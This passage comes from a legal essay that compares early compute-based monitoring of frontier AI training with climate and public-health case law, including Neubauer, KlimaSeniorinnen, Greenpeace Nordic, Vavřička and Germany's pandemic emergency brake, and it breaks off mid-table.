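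Take a dangerous capability that needs 10²⁶ operations of training today, the figure at which California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ in ninety days. A developer would therefore need some 32,000 chips to finish the training in that time. If the trend continued for five years, and chips did not improve at all, the requirement would fall as follows:

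| Computing power needed halves every | Operations needed after five years | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | about 1,650 |
| 8 months | 5.5 × 10²³ | about 180 |
| 5 months | 2.4 × 10²² | about 8 |

Under the slowest trend, the state would still be monitoring data centres. Under the middle trend, it would also have to monitor many universities and medium-sized companies. Eight chips fit in a single server, and after ten years of halving every eight months, one chip would be enough.

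The requirement may fall less than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the gains they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design that modern language models use. Its advantage grows with computing power, so progress for small models has been much slower than the average. But better chips would further reduce the number needed.

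### What early monitoring would have to achieve

Algorithms would continue to improve under monitoring, so the number of chips needed would still fall. In *Neubauer*, extra time was valuable because people could use it to develop alternatives to fossil fuels. The argument for monitoring AI needs a similar use for the extra time.

Officials could use the time to find out which capabilities are dangerous before they spread. They could require developers to secure the weights, the files that contain a trained model, since anyone who obtains them can run the model without training it. Above all, society could build defences that do not depend on watching computers, for example by repairing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The state may never need to monitor small users if those defences work, but otherwise early monitoring will only have delayed wider surveillance.

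Alexy's weights give a rough idea of how strong the evidence would have to be. Suppose monitoring a few companies is a light restriction (1), the later surveillance would be a serious one (4), and the interests are equally important in the abstract. If the present restriction is certain, the argument succeeds only if the chance that monitoring now averts the later surveillance is above 25%. For that to happen, the capability must be dangerous, it must become cheap, the state must otherwise respond with wide surveillance, and early monitoring must prevent that response. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 24% and the argument narrowly fails. If monitoring is a moderate restriction (2), the chance must be above 50%.

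The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the argument is much stronger for measures that interfere little with rights. Fairly weak evidence could justify a duty to report large training runs, while inspecting what the chips are processing would require much stronger evidence. The parliamentary research service likewise notes that German legislatures have wide latitude when a matter is complex and still developing, and when they interfere only mildly with rights.

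### Where the comparison is weak

AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget. The Court could rely on physics for the link between emissions and warming, and on the IPCC's careful review of the evidence for the size of the budget. No comparable method exists for estimating how much computing power a dangerous capability requires, or when small users will have that much. But the judges accepted a budget that might be wrong by several gigatonnes, so a government would need only a range that experts had derived by a method others could check, not an exact figure.

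The lack of an equivalent to Article 20a for AI is a bigger legal problem. The advance effect in *Neubauer* arose because the constitution itself would require restrictions as the carbon budget ran out. For AI, only the general duty to protect life could require such restrictions. The Court did say that this duty reinforces the obligation to restrict emissions, so it could in principle contribute to an advance effect. But the duty leaves the state so much choice that wide surveillance would rarely be the only lawful response. A citizen who sued for early monitoring on this ground would probably lose, as the student did over pensions. A government defending a monitoring law only has to show that avoiding later surveillance is a good reason for acting now.

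The causes also differ. The Climate Change Act allowed the emissions that used up the budget, whereas a state's failure to monitor data centres does not make algorithms more efficient. The closest parallel to emitting CO2 is publishing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody can undo once people have copied them. The argument from future freedom is therefore better suited to rules on securing or releasing weights than to monitoring alone.

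Finally, monitoring might grow into the surveillance it was meant to prevent. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would gradually stop covering the dangerous capability. To keep covering it in the middle case above, the state would have to lower the threshold about 180-fold in five years, and expanding monitoring would be easier for an agency that already had inspectors and databases than for one starting from nothing. Opponents could use *Neubauer* to argue that a monitoring law itself endangers future freedom. This would probably fail as a separate claim, since the law would make wider surveillance easier without making it legally necessary, but it is a strong argument when assessing the fair balance.

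The Court's remedy in *Neubauer* suggests a partial safeguard. The Court required parliament to decide the size of future emission allowances itself. A monitoring law could similarly let only parliament lower the threshold, after a public debate. The law could also expire unless parliament renewed it, so that the government would regularly have to show what it had done with the time gained.

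## KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland: a global and gradual danger

In *Neubauer* the German judges rejected the complaint that the state was doing too little to protect people from climate change. Three years later, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a similar complaint in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). The applicants were an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, with an average age of 73, and four of its members. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for women of that age.

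In November 2016 the applicants asked the Swiss authorities to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The environment department dismissed the request without considering its substance, and two Swiss courts did the same. The Federal Supreme Court thought climate change did not affect the four women intensely enough, and that there was still some time before warming reached a critical limit. The Grand Chamber in Strasbourg gave its judgment on 9 April 2024.

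### Why the older case law did not fit

In a case such as *Öneryıldız*, judges could point to one rubbish tip, the people living beside it and the equipment that might have saved them. In paragraphs 415 to 421 the Court explained why climate change is different:

- Emissions come from a multitude of sources, and the harm comes from their total.
- CO2 is not toxic at ordinary concentrations. It harms people through a long chain of events, from warming to extreme weather to floods or wildfires, and nobody can say exactly when and where these will happen.
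- The main sources are ordinary activities such as transport, housing and farming, so a state cannot remove the danger by regulating a few hazardous sites.
- Stopping climate change requires a transformation of much of the economy. Present and future generations have to share the burden, and future generations have no say in today's decisions.

The Court therefore refused to apply its environmental case law directly to climate change. It kept the regulatory duty as a starting point and held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on their lives, health and quality of life. The state's primary duty is to adopt, and apply in practice, rules capable of mitigating those effects.

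Switzerland had cited its small share of global emissions, implying that nothing it did would make much difference. The judges called this the "drop in the ocean" argument. They answered it in paragraph 444 with the standard from *Kotilainen*, under which a measure does not have to be certain to prevent the harm. Each state is responsible for its own share and cannot excuse itself by pointing to others. Without this rule, no state would be responsible for a danger to which many states contribute.

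The Court had little difficulty with the science. Neither Switzerland nor the eight governments that intervened challenged the IPCC's findings, and nobody denied that there was a climate emergency. The judges praised the IPCC's methods for reviewing evidence and correcting errors, and accepted as fact that there were "sufficiently reliable indications" of a serious threat to human rights. The parties disagreed about several studies of Swiss policy, but the judges left that dispute open because they could decide the case without resolving it. The German judges in the collider case had a much harder question before them, because the parties disagreed about whether any danger existed.

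### Who may complain

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a complaint brought on behalf of the public at large. This made it hard to decide who counted as a victim, because climate change affects everyone to some degree. A broad definition would have let almost anybody ask the Court to review a country's climate policy, but one that was too narrow might have kept obvious government failures from ever coming before it.

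The Court's solution was to make it very difficult for individuals to qualify as victims, but easier for associations to bring claims without that status. Under paragraph 487, an individual must show a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change, and a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The Court described this threshold as "especially high".

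None of the four women met the test for victim status. Ruth Schaub, who was born in 1931 and died during the proceedings, had a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. Another woman had heart trouble and spent the hottest days indoors with the blinds down, and a third had asthma and chronic lung disease. The Court accepted that heatwaves reduced their quality of life, but it saw no critical medical condition that they could not relieve by taking reasonable precautions or using the adaptation measures available in Switzerland. The fourth woman had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat. All seventeen judges found the four complaints inadmissible.

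The association succeeded under a separate test. According to paragraph 502, an association may bring a climate case if:

- it is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there;
- it pursues a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there; and
- it is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people who face specific threats from climate change to their lives, health or well-being.

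An association does not have to show that any of the people it represents would qualify as victims themselves. The Court drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to justice. It also reasoned that collective action may be the only way for people with little political influence, including the young, to be heard.

The result is that an association may complain on behalf of women who could not complain for themselves. This looks odd, but it is easier to defend given how heat kills. The judgment refers to studies that attribute tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves, so it is practically certain that some older women will die, but hardly any of them can prove beforehand that she will be among the dead. An association can represent a group in which deaths are predictable even if nobody can tell who will die. However,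 the Court developed this test specifically for climate change and did not say that it applies to other dangers that threaten a whole population.

### "Real and imminent" for a slow danger

The women had also relied on Article 2. In environmental cases, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether there is a "real and imminent" risk to life, which is similar to the "real and immediate" risk in *Osman*. In paragraph 512, it explained that a real risk is a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat. To be imminent, the threat must be close to the person in both space and time.

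Paragraph 513 adapts this test to climate change. The judges noted a grave risk that the harm will become inevitable and irreversible, and that dangerous events will probably become more frequent and severe. They therefore held that the threat to life must still be real in the sense just described, and must contain "an element of material and temporal proximity" to the harm. They added that if an individual did qualify as a victim, a serious risk of a significant decline in life expectancy ought to be enough for Article 2 to apply.

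The new wording softens the requirement of imminence without removing it. With only an "element" of proximity required, the danger need not be as close as an attack expected within days, but a forecast for the distant future is not enough. The following year the Court used very similar words about the toxic waste in Campania, and in that case it did find a violation of Article 2.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the Court never applied the restated test. It rejected the Article 2 claim only for the four individuals, because they were not victims, although some summaries omit this distinction. In paragraph 536, on the association's complaint, the Court called it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings had consequences serious enough for Article 2, and the judges voted unanimously that they did not need to decide. They examined the complaint under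 Article 8 alone, explaining that the principles under the two articles are very largely the same. The leading European judgment on climate change is therefore, strictly speaking, about private and family life and not the right to life.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands had gone further in *Urgenda v Netherlands*, decided on 20 December 2019. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, wanted the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by the end of 2020, the same figure the Swiss women had asked for. The court relied on both Article 2 and Article 8. It held that a danger is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, so Article 2 also covers risks that may only materialise in the longer term. It ordered the state to meet the 25% target.

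*Urgenda* removed the requirement of closeness in time that the Strasbourg court later kept in a weaker form. The Dutch reading fits *Öneryıldız* well, since methane had threatened the people of Ümraniye for years before it exploded. But it leaves the word "immediate" with little meaning, because a danger could directly threaten a whole population and still be fifty years away. The Strasbourg judges did not have to choose between the two readings, because heatwaves were already killing people. A court considering a catastrophe that has not begun would find it harder to avoid that choice.

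### Considerable weight and a split margin

Paragraphs 542 and 543 are the most useful part of the judgment for a government that wants to use the duty to protect as a counterweight. In paragraph 542 the European Court of Human Rights held that protecting the climate "should carry considerable weight in the weighing-up of any competing considerations". It gave these reasons:

- scientific evidence shows how climate change affects Convention rights, and how urgent it is to act;
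- the consequences are severe, and there is a grave risk that they will become irreversible;
- scientists, politicians and courts recognise the link between climate change and human rights;
- the effects of emissions are global and do not stop at a state's borders; and
- states have generally done too little about the risks over the past several decades.

In paragraph 543, the Court gave states a "reduced" margin of appreciation in deciding whether to commit to combating climate change and in setting their goals. It left them a wide margin in choosing the means, including how to set priorities and spend their resources. The Court justified the reduced margin by the gravity of the threat, the general consensus about what is at stake, and the states' own commitments to become carbon neutral. A government may therefore choose between a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating, for example, but it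 has much less freedom to decide not to aim for carbon neutrality.

The phrase "any competing considerations" is broad enough to include the rights of people burdened by climate measures. But nobody in this case complained about such a measure. The competing considerations were Switzerland's reasons for doing less, so the Court did not have to weigh climate protection against individual rights such as a homeowner's property rights.

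The Court did refer to one case in which it had discussed such a conflict. Paragraph 447 quotes a 2008 judgment, *Turgut and Others v. Turkey*, according to which even certain fundamental rights, such as ownership, should not have priority over protecting the environment. Turkey still lost that case, because it had taken land from its owners without compensation. *Turgut* gave the environment this weight as an important public interest, so a government can rely on it even without a duty to protect life.

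The reasons listed in paragraph 542 support the same conclusion. They concern the danger, the evidence for it and what states have done about it, and these facts also explain why states have a duty to act. If a government proved that a danger was grave and well documented, and then claimed additional weight because the law obliged it to respond, it would be counting those facts twice. In Alexy's formula, gravity already raises the importance of what the measure protects, and good evidence raises the reliability of the forecast. A government facing a different danger could rely on the Court's conclusion only if it could offer comparable reasons. Whether it could do so for AI depends on the state of the science and on what governments have promised.

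A government can rely on the wide margin on means to answer people who want protection and say the state should have chosen a different method. But the margin does not settle how far the chosen method may restrict somebody else's rights, because that depends on the right in question.

Goals and means are also hard to separate. A carbon budget limits total emissions, so it could be part of a country's goal, but it could also be a planning tool for reaching that goal. The Court repeated that the methods of climate policy fall within the wide margin, but it counted the lack of any budget against Switzerland. A state therefore cannot always know which margin judges will apply.

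### What states have to do

Paragraph 548 requires every state to reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to reaching net neutrality within, in principle, the next three decades. Paragraph 550 lists what the Court will look for. The authorities must have due regard to the need to:

- set a timeline for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget for the same period, or quantify future emissions in an equivalent way;
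- set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or by another method, that can in principle meet the overall goal in time;
- provide evidence that they are meeting their targets or are on course to do so;
- keep the targets up to date with due diligence, using the best available evidence; and
- act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner.

The Court assesses these points together, so one shortcoming does not necessarily put a state in breach. States must also adapt to the warming already happening, give the public access to the relevant studies, and consider the views of affected people.

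Switzerland failed on several points. Its CO2 Act required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, although the government had noted in 2009 that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25% to 40%. Switzerland missed even the lower target, as its average emissions from 2013 to 2020 were only about 11% below the 1990 level. In June 2021 voters rejected a stricter law in a referendum, and Parliament then extended the old law only until 2024. A new Climate Act set targets from 2031 and aimed for net zero by 2050, but no targets covered 2025 to 2030.

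Switzerland had also not worked out a carbon budget. The government argued that there was no established method for calculating one, but the Court disagreed, citing the German court's reasoning in *Neubauer*. The association estimated that Switzerland had a remaining budget of 0.44 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020 for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Under its current plans, the country would use this up by about 2034. The Court did not adopt this figure, but doubted that a state could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying them at all.

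The Court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court by failing to engage seriously with its case. It ordered Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs but did not prescribe specific measures. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, has to supervise Switzerland's compliance with the judgment.

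### Judge Eicke's dissent

Judge Eicke, who had also dissented in *Kotilainen*, cast the only vote against. He shared the majority's view of climate change and the urgency of acting on it, and he agreed that the Swiss courts should have heard the case. But he thought the majority had created a new right with no basis in the Convention. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly proposed an additional protocol on a healthy environment since 1999, but the states had never adopted one. In his view, judges could not use interpretation to add a right that governments had deliberately left out.

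He called the majority's approach to standing "the worst of both worlds". The majority had found only that these four individuals had produced too little evidence to qualify as victims, not that individuals could never qualify. He therefore saw no gap in protection that would justify letting an association complain instead. He believed the Court had created the *actio popularis* it said it wanted to avoid, because the association did not have to represent people who met the test for victims.

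Eicke also doubted that the Court could supervise climate policy. Switzerland's latest report under the UN climate treaty ran to 297 pages, and a team of 21 specialists had reviewed its previous submissions, while the Court has no comparable staff. He wrote that the majority had "tried to run before it could walk", and he feared that litigation would distract governments from tackling climate change and give people false hope.

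His argument about expertise is more persuasive as a warning about later cases than on the facts of this one. The majority did not need specialists to see that Swiss law contained no targets for 2025 to 2030, or that the country had missed a target by its own account. But judges would need a lot of technical help to decide whether a government had updated its targets according to the best available evidence, which paragraph 550 also requires. His criticism of the majority's test for standing is stronger, because although the test excludes associations with no real connection to the people they claim to represent, a serious environmental organisation in almost any member state could meet it.

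In paragraph 412, the majority replied to the broader charge. They said that courts cannot replace parliaments, but that democracy is more than the will of the majority, and judges have to check that governments comply with the law. Like the German judges in *Neubauer*, they also worried that short-term politics would neglect future generations, and they saw this as an added reason for judicial review. Eicke was troubled that a referendum had contributed to the gap for which the Court blamed Switzerland. The majority considered that a state remains responsible under the Convention however it organises its legislation.

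### Switzerland's response

*On the road with the KlimaSeniorinnen* (Kaminski, 2026) describes the women celebrating in Strasbourg. In June 2024, however, both chambers of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations in which they accused the Court of judicial activism and saw no reason for Switzerland to do anything further. In August the government took a similar position, saying that Switzerland already met the requirements, partly because of a revised CO2 Act with measures up to 2030. It also objected to the Court's rule on associations.

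The campaigners disagree. Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), an October press release, accuses Switzerland of still refusing to implement the judgment and of now also rejecting an independent national council to monitor its climate policy. The new Act fills the most obvious gap, the missing rules for 2025 to 2030. It is less clear whether Switzerland has met the requirement for a carbon budget, because the Court accepted an equivalent method of quantification without explaining what would count as one.

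### Greenpeace Nordic: a duty to assess before approving

The European Court of Human Rights applied the new principles to oil and gas in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided on 28 October 2025 and final since 28 January 2026. In 2016 Norway had granted ten licences to explore for petroleum in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six young people complained that the authorities had not properly assessed the climate effects, including emissions from burning Norwegian oil and gas abroad.

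The six young people lacked standing for much the same reasons as the Swiss women. Some described climate anxiety or grief, but none submitted a medical certificate. Three were Sámi, an indigenous people whose fishing and reindeer herding depend on a stable climate. The judges accepted that climate change threatens the Sámi way of life, but not that these three personally faced intense enough hardship. The organisations did have standing, although one of them, Greenpeace Nordic, has supporters and donors instead of members. The companies had since given up the licences, but that also made no difference.

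The Court repeated that climate protection should carry considerable weight. It then set out a procedural duty in paragraphs 318 and 319. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that may contribute to serious climate harm, there must be an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment, carried out in good faith and based on the best available science. For petroleum production, it must include an estimate of emissions at home and abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their legal obligations, and consult the public while all options are still open.

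Norway's assessments before 2016 had not been fully comprehensive, but the judges unanimously found no violation (Heri and Jamali 2025, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*). Norwegian law requires a further approval before production starts, and the government could complete the assessment then. León Roubaud and Quaedvlieg, in *Greenpeace Nordic*, observe that the Court again left the authorities a wide margin, which makes sense because the timing of an assessment is a question of means.

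The judges may have been too trusting. They acknowledged that the ministry had apparently approved several production projects without assessing their combustion emissions, but relied partly on an official assurance that it would assess them from now on. The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign, which intervened in the case, had told them that the old practice continued despite such assurances. The applicants still treated the ruling as a success. In Greenpeace's *European human rights court sets climate limits for the oil industry*, the head of Greenpeace Norway calls it "a major step forward", because governments now have to assess the global effects before approving new fields.

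In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court gave climate protection considerable weight and the state still won, so that weight does not decide a case by itself. The duty to assess burdens other people less than any other part of this case law. It requires a company or a ministry to collect information about a dangerous project, which is much easier to justify than stopping the project.

### The advisory opinions and the cases of 2026

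The European Court of Human Rights cited opinions from other international courts to support the duty to assess. In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, published an advisory opinion on the climate emergency. It stated that any project that risks significant greenhouse gas emissions must undergo a climate impact assessment, and it recognised a human right to a healthy climate. Later that month the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an opinion that the General Assembly had requested in 2023. It derived a duty to carry out climate assessments from the duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment.

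Customary law develops from the general practice of states and binds them even if they have not joined a particular treaty. The opinion from The Hague therefore suggests that a state's duty to prevent grave cross-border harm does not depend entirely on its promises to do so, whereas the reduced margin in *KlimaSeniorinnen* rested partly on such promises. But advisory opinions are not binding as judgments are, and both courts were discussing a danger that many treaties already addressed.

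Other attempts to enforce climate targets have met procedural obstacles. CAN Europe's *EU Court rejects 2030 climate targets case* (2026) reports that the General Court of the European Union declined to consider whether the EU's 2030 targets comply with EU environmental law. In Strasbourg, three-judge panels rejected climate complaints against Italy and Germany in 2025. In the German case, *Engels and Others*, the panel held that the complaint fell outside the scope of Article 2, a question the Grand Chamber had left open a year earlier.

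No individual has yet met the test for victims of climate change. Mex Müllner, who has a form of multiple sclerosis that worsens in the heat, may have the best chance of doing so in a pending complaint against Austria. Jezebel's *Can You Sue Your Nation for the Effects of Climate Change?* describes the case as slow-moving but notes that it could lead to the first recognition of such a victim. Unlike the Swiss women, Müllner may be able to show a serious condition that ordinary precautions cannot relieve.

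## Compulsory vaccination and pandemic curfews: the duty used to justify restrictions

In the climate cases, the applicants wanted their governments to protect them more. Governments also cite the duty to protect life when people complain that a protective measure goes too far. A leading example is *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on 8 April 2021. The judgment came during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the case was about ordinary childhood vaccines.

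### The Czech vaccination rule

Czech law requires permanent residents to have routine vaccinations, which at the time covered nine diseases. Parents are responsible for children under fifteen. Nobody may vaccinate a child by force, but a parent who refuses commits a minor offence and risks a fine of up to 10,000 korunas, or nearly €400. Nurseries may admit only children who have had the required vaccines, are already immune or cannot have them for medical reasons.

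Pavel Vavřička refused to have his two children, aged 14 and 13, vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. In 2003 the authorities ordered him to pay about €110 in total for a fine and costs. He argued that his refusal endangered nobody, because the last case of polio was in 1960, hepatitis B affected only high-risk groups, and people do not catch tetanus from one another.

The other five applicants were children whom nurseries had turned away. One of them, Markéta Novotná, had held a place at a Montessori nursery for two years when her paediatrician told the principal that the girl had never had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

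The Czech Constitutional Court had already allowed an exception to the rule in 2011, when it held in Vavřička's case that the authorities must waive the penalty if exceptional circumstances require them to respect a person's autonomy. The exception did not help him because he had raised his convictions late and had said his reasons were mainly about health.

### How the Strasbourg court reviewed the rule

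The European Court of Human Rights found an interference with private life under Article 8, although none of the disputed vaccinations had taken place. The vaccination rule had a proper legal basis and pursued two aims listed in Article 8, the protection of health and of the rights of others. It protected vaccinated children directly, and it also protected children who cannot be vaccinated and so depend on herd immunity (enough people around them being immune to stop a disease from spreading).

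The Court then gave the Czech authorities a wide margin of appreciation. A compulsory medical procedure concerns an intimate part of life, which would normally narrow the margin, but the Court gave this less weight because Czech law did not allow vaccination by force. European states agreed that vaccination is one of the most successful and cost-effective health measures, but disagreed about whether to make it compulsory.

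After accepting that there was a pressing social need for the rule and sufficient reasons for it, the Court considered whether its effects were proportionate. Several facts counted in the government's favour:

- Scientists considered the vaccines effective and safe. Of about 100,000 children vaccinated each year, five or six suffered serious and potentially lifelong damage, or roughly one in 17,000 to 20,000.
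- The law allowed exemptions on medical grounds, and the constitutional case law allowed them on grounds of conscience.
- The authorities could fine a parent only once, and Vavřička's fine was towards the lower end of the scale.
- The excluded children could still go to primary school.
- The applicants could challenge the decisions all the way up to the Constitutional Court.

The Court accepted that the children had lost an important opportunity to learn and develop. But in paragraph 306 it held that a state may require people for whom vaccination poses only a "remote risk" to accept it, out of social solidarity with the few vulnerable children who cannot be vaccinated. Other countries managed with milder policies, but the judges asked only whether the Czech authorities had stayed within their margin of appreciation. They found no violation of Article 8, by sixteen votes to one.

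### What paragraph 282 contributed

In paragraph 282, when deciding whether compulsory vaccination met a pressing social need, the Court recalled that Articles 2 and 8 oblige states "to take appropriate measures to protect the life and health" of people within their jurisdiction. It cited several earlier cases, including *Kotilainen*, and mentioned similar obligations in other treaties.

In the next paragraph the Court cited the Czech medical authorities' firm belief that vaccination should remain compulsory, and their warning that health would be at risk if it became voluntary and fewer people took part. In paragraph 284 it concluded that there was a pressing social need "in view of these submissions" and of the experts' clear stance. It did not return to the duty to protect life when it examined the government's reasons, the exemptions and the sanctions.

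Commentators disagree about how much the duty mattered. Ważyńska-Finck (2021), in *Anti-vaxxers before the Strasbourg Court*, reads the judgment as finding a pressing social need because the authorities were bound by their positive obligations. That reading fits the order of the judgment's paragraphs, but the Court's stated conclusion rests on the expert evidence. The duty explains why a state must address infectious disease, but not why the Czech Republic needed compulsion when other states relied on recommendations.

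Judge Lemmens, who agreed with the majority on Article 8, described compulsory vaccination as one way in which the authorities "choose to fulfil" their positive obligation. This wording is more accurate than saying that the duty required compulsion, because that would mean states with voluntary programmes were in breach, which the Court did not say.

### Was there a positive obligation at all?

Stoyanova (2026), in *Positive Obligations as Coercive ‘Rights’ and Compulsory Vaccination under the European Convention*, goes further and argues that the Court was wrong to invoke a positive obligation. A state may protect public health as a general interest, but it has a human rights obligation only if it owes particular measures to somebody, and the Court named neither the measures nor the people. The operational duty, for instance, requires a real and immediate risk, and the Court mentioned no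 immediate risk to anyone.

Stoyanova's worry is that a government gains extra legitimacy by presenting coercion as something human rights law commands.

Her point about immediacy is weaker against the regulatory duty, which, as she acknowledges, can apply without an immediate risk. The Court has also accepted that a state can owe protection to a population even when nobody can identify the future victims. A government that let its vaccination programme collapse during a measles outbreak might well breach the Convention. But her point about measures holds for both duties, because both let the state choose how to fulfil them.

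The Court has not followed paragraph 282 consistently. Stoyanova lists later judgments that repeat the idea, including *Pasquinelli and Others v. San Marino* (2024), about COVID-19 vaccination of health workers. In a case about France's ban on buying sex, the Court cited *Vavřička* on the margin of appreciation but did not use the argument from positive obligations. When Muslim applicants challenged a Belgian ban on slaughtering animals without stunning them first, the Court accepted animal welfare as part of public morality, said it did not need to decide whether the ban also protected other people's rights, and found no violation.

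### Judge Wojtyczek's dissent

Judge Wojtyczek criticised the Czech government for not producing good evidence for compulsory vaccination, but he did not object to it in principle. He wrote that it saves many lives and that such evidence would probably have justified it for most of the diseases, even under a very strict test.

He wanted the Court to examine each disease separately, considering how quickly it spreads, how dangerous it is, how well the vaccine works, how often the vaccine causes harm, and what share of people must be vaccinated to stop transmission. Tetanus, for example, does not pass between people, so vaccinating one child does not protect another, and the argument from social solidarity does not apply. The majority answered that a state may also require a vaccine to protect the child who receives it. Ważyńska-Finck agrees that this can be a good reason, but criticises the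 Court for mixing it with the public health argument.

Wojtyczek also thought the margin should have been narrow. The Court's earlier cases on health policy concerned people who wanted treatment, whereas these applicants wanted the state not to interfere with their bodies or their children's. And many countries apparently reached their health targets without compulsion, which suggested a milder measure would work.

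He argued that experts can calculate a risk, but that medical training gives them no special authority to make the value judgment of whether people should have to accept it. In his view, the majority had treated experts' policy recommendations as scientific findings.

This criticism matters because a duty to protect life cannot make up for missing evidence that compulsion works better than persuasion. The dissent's weakness is that precise figures for each disease would hardly have changed the result, as Wojtyczek himself suggests. The fine was small and the exclusion was temporary. The same lack of evidence would have been more serious if the authorities had used force.

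### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's pandemic restrictions were much harsher than Vavřička's fine. The Fourth Act to Protect the Population During an Epidemic Situation of National Significance took effect on 23 April 2021 and introduced the "federal emergency brake". It applied in any city or district where the recorded seven-day total of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days. The restrictions began two days later and ended two days after the figure had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. The scheme expired on 30 June.

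While the brake applied, members of one household could meet only one other person, plus that person's children under 14. People had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., except for work, medical emergencies, childcare and other weighty reasons. They could exercise alone outside until midnight.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to suspend the curfew. The court refused on 5 May 2021, without deciding whether the curfew was constitutional. It ruled on seven sets of complaints on 19 November, months after the restrictions had expired. In *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), eight judges unanimously upheld the curfew and the contact restrictions.

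Parliament said it was acting to fulfil its duty to protect life and health under Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, and the Court accepted this as a legitimate purpose. A related purpose was to keep hospitals able to treat both COVID-19 patients and other patients.

The judges had detailed evidence of the danger. On 22 April 2021, German intensive care units held 5,049 COVID-19 patients. They had admitted 581 since the day before, and 111 had died. A more contagious variant was spreading, and only 6.9% of the population had received two vaccine doses.

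The benefit of a curfew was less certain. Parliament reasoned that people would hold fewer and shorter private gatherings if they could not travel home late at night. The twelve medical and scientific bodies that answered the Court's questions agreed that fewer contacts mean fewer infections. But experts had not settled how much a curfew adds, because governments had always combined it with other measures.

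The complainants argued that the curfew was unnecessary because the authorities should first have enforced the existing rules. The Court replied that police would then have had to enter people's homes to check who was there, which would have been no milder. In assessing the fair balance, the judges considered the curfew a severe restriction, especially alongside the other rules, and noted that people cannot make up for lost meetings with family or friends. But it lasted about two months, applied only where infections were high, covered hours when most people are at home, and had many exceptions. The judges added that extensive curfews are an option only in situations of "extreme danger".

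### Latitude when the science is uncertain

Paragraph 171 of the order explains how judges should treat uncertain facts. When a measure seriously restricts rights, the state may not simply resolve every doubt against the people it restricts. But if scientific knowledge is tentative and protection is urgently needed, parliament may act on a "context-appropriate and tenable assessment" of the available evidence. The Court allowed this because parliament has a democratic mandate to resolve conflicts between very important interests.

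The duty to protect appears in this passage, so it may have helped to relax the test. But the Federal Constitutional Court repeated the same rule when it discussed suitability and necessity, and there it referred only to "important" or "significant" constitutional interests. Parliament therefore seems to have gained latitude because lives were at stake and the science was incomplete, whether or not it had a duty to act.

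A forecast that turns out to be wrong does not make a law unconstitutional from the start, because judges consider what parliament could have known when it acted. But the longer a restriction lasts, the less parliament may rely on an uncertain forecast if it could have obtained better information. Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, was continuously collecting data, and the curfew expired before this limit became a problem.

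### Did the German judges defer too much?

Many German lawyers argued that the Court left parliament so much room that proportionality no longer effectively limited even massive restrictions. Froese reviews this criticism in *Judicial Restraint or Activism?*, including an article by Oliver Lepsius titled "Destructive potential for the constitutional state". Froese herself sees a structural difficulty, because life ranks so high that almost any measure to protect it can appear appropriate. The journalist Jens Thurau also expected the decision to give lawmakers more leeway in future (Thurau 2021, *German top court gives state more freedom to tackle pandemic*).

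Froese nevertheless thinks it is too simple to call the court passive. The judges insisted that the ordinary standards for restricting rights apply in full during a pandemic. In a parallel decision on school closures, they recognised for the first time that children have a constitutional right to school education. This only partly answers the criticism that the court was passive, because it upheld the closures too.

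A better defence is that the judges did examine the evidence. They consulted scientists and checked the basis for parliament's view of the danger. They also contrasted their approach with that of France's Constitutional Council, which had looked only for evident errors. In April 2021 nobody could have proved precisely what a curfew would achieve, so a much stricter test would have prevented parliament from imposing a curfew until it was too late to help.

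The critics have a stronger case about the curfew itself. The judges accepted as tenable parliament's conclusion that the curfew would play an important role in the overall strategy, although nobody could fully separate its effect from that of the other measures. An uncertain effect may be enough for suitability, but the fair balance should depend on how much protection the restriction provides, and the judges largely relied on parliament's own assessment of that.

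### What a duty adds to a permitted aim

One way to test the importance of the duty is to remove it from the reasoning. Suppose the law merely permitted the state to protect life, and everything else stayed the same, including the danger and the evidence. If each step still holds, the duty added nothing to the result. The following reasons would remain:

| Step | Czech vaccination | German curfew |
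|---|---|---|
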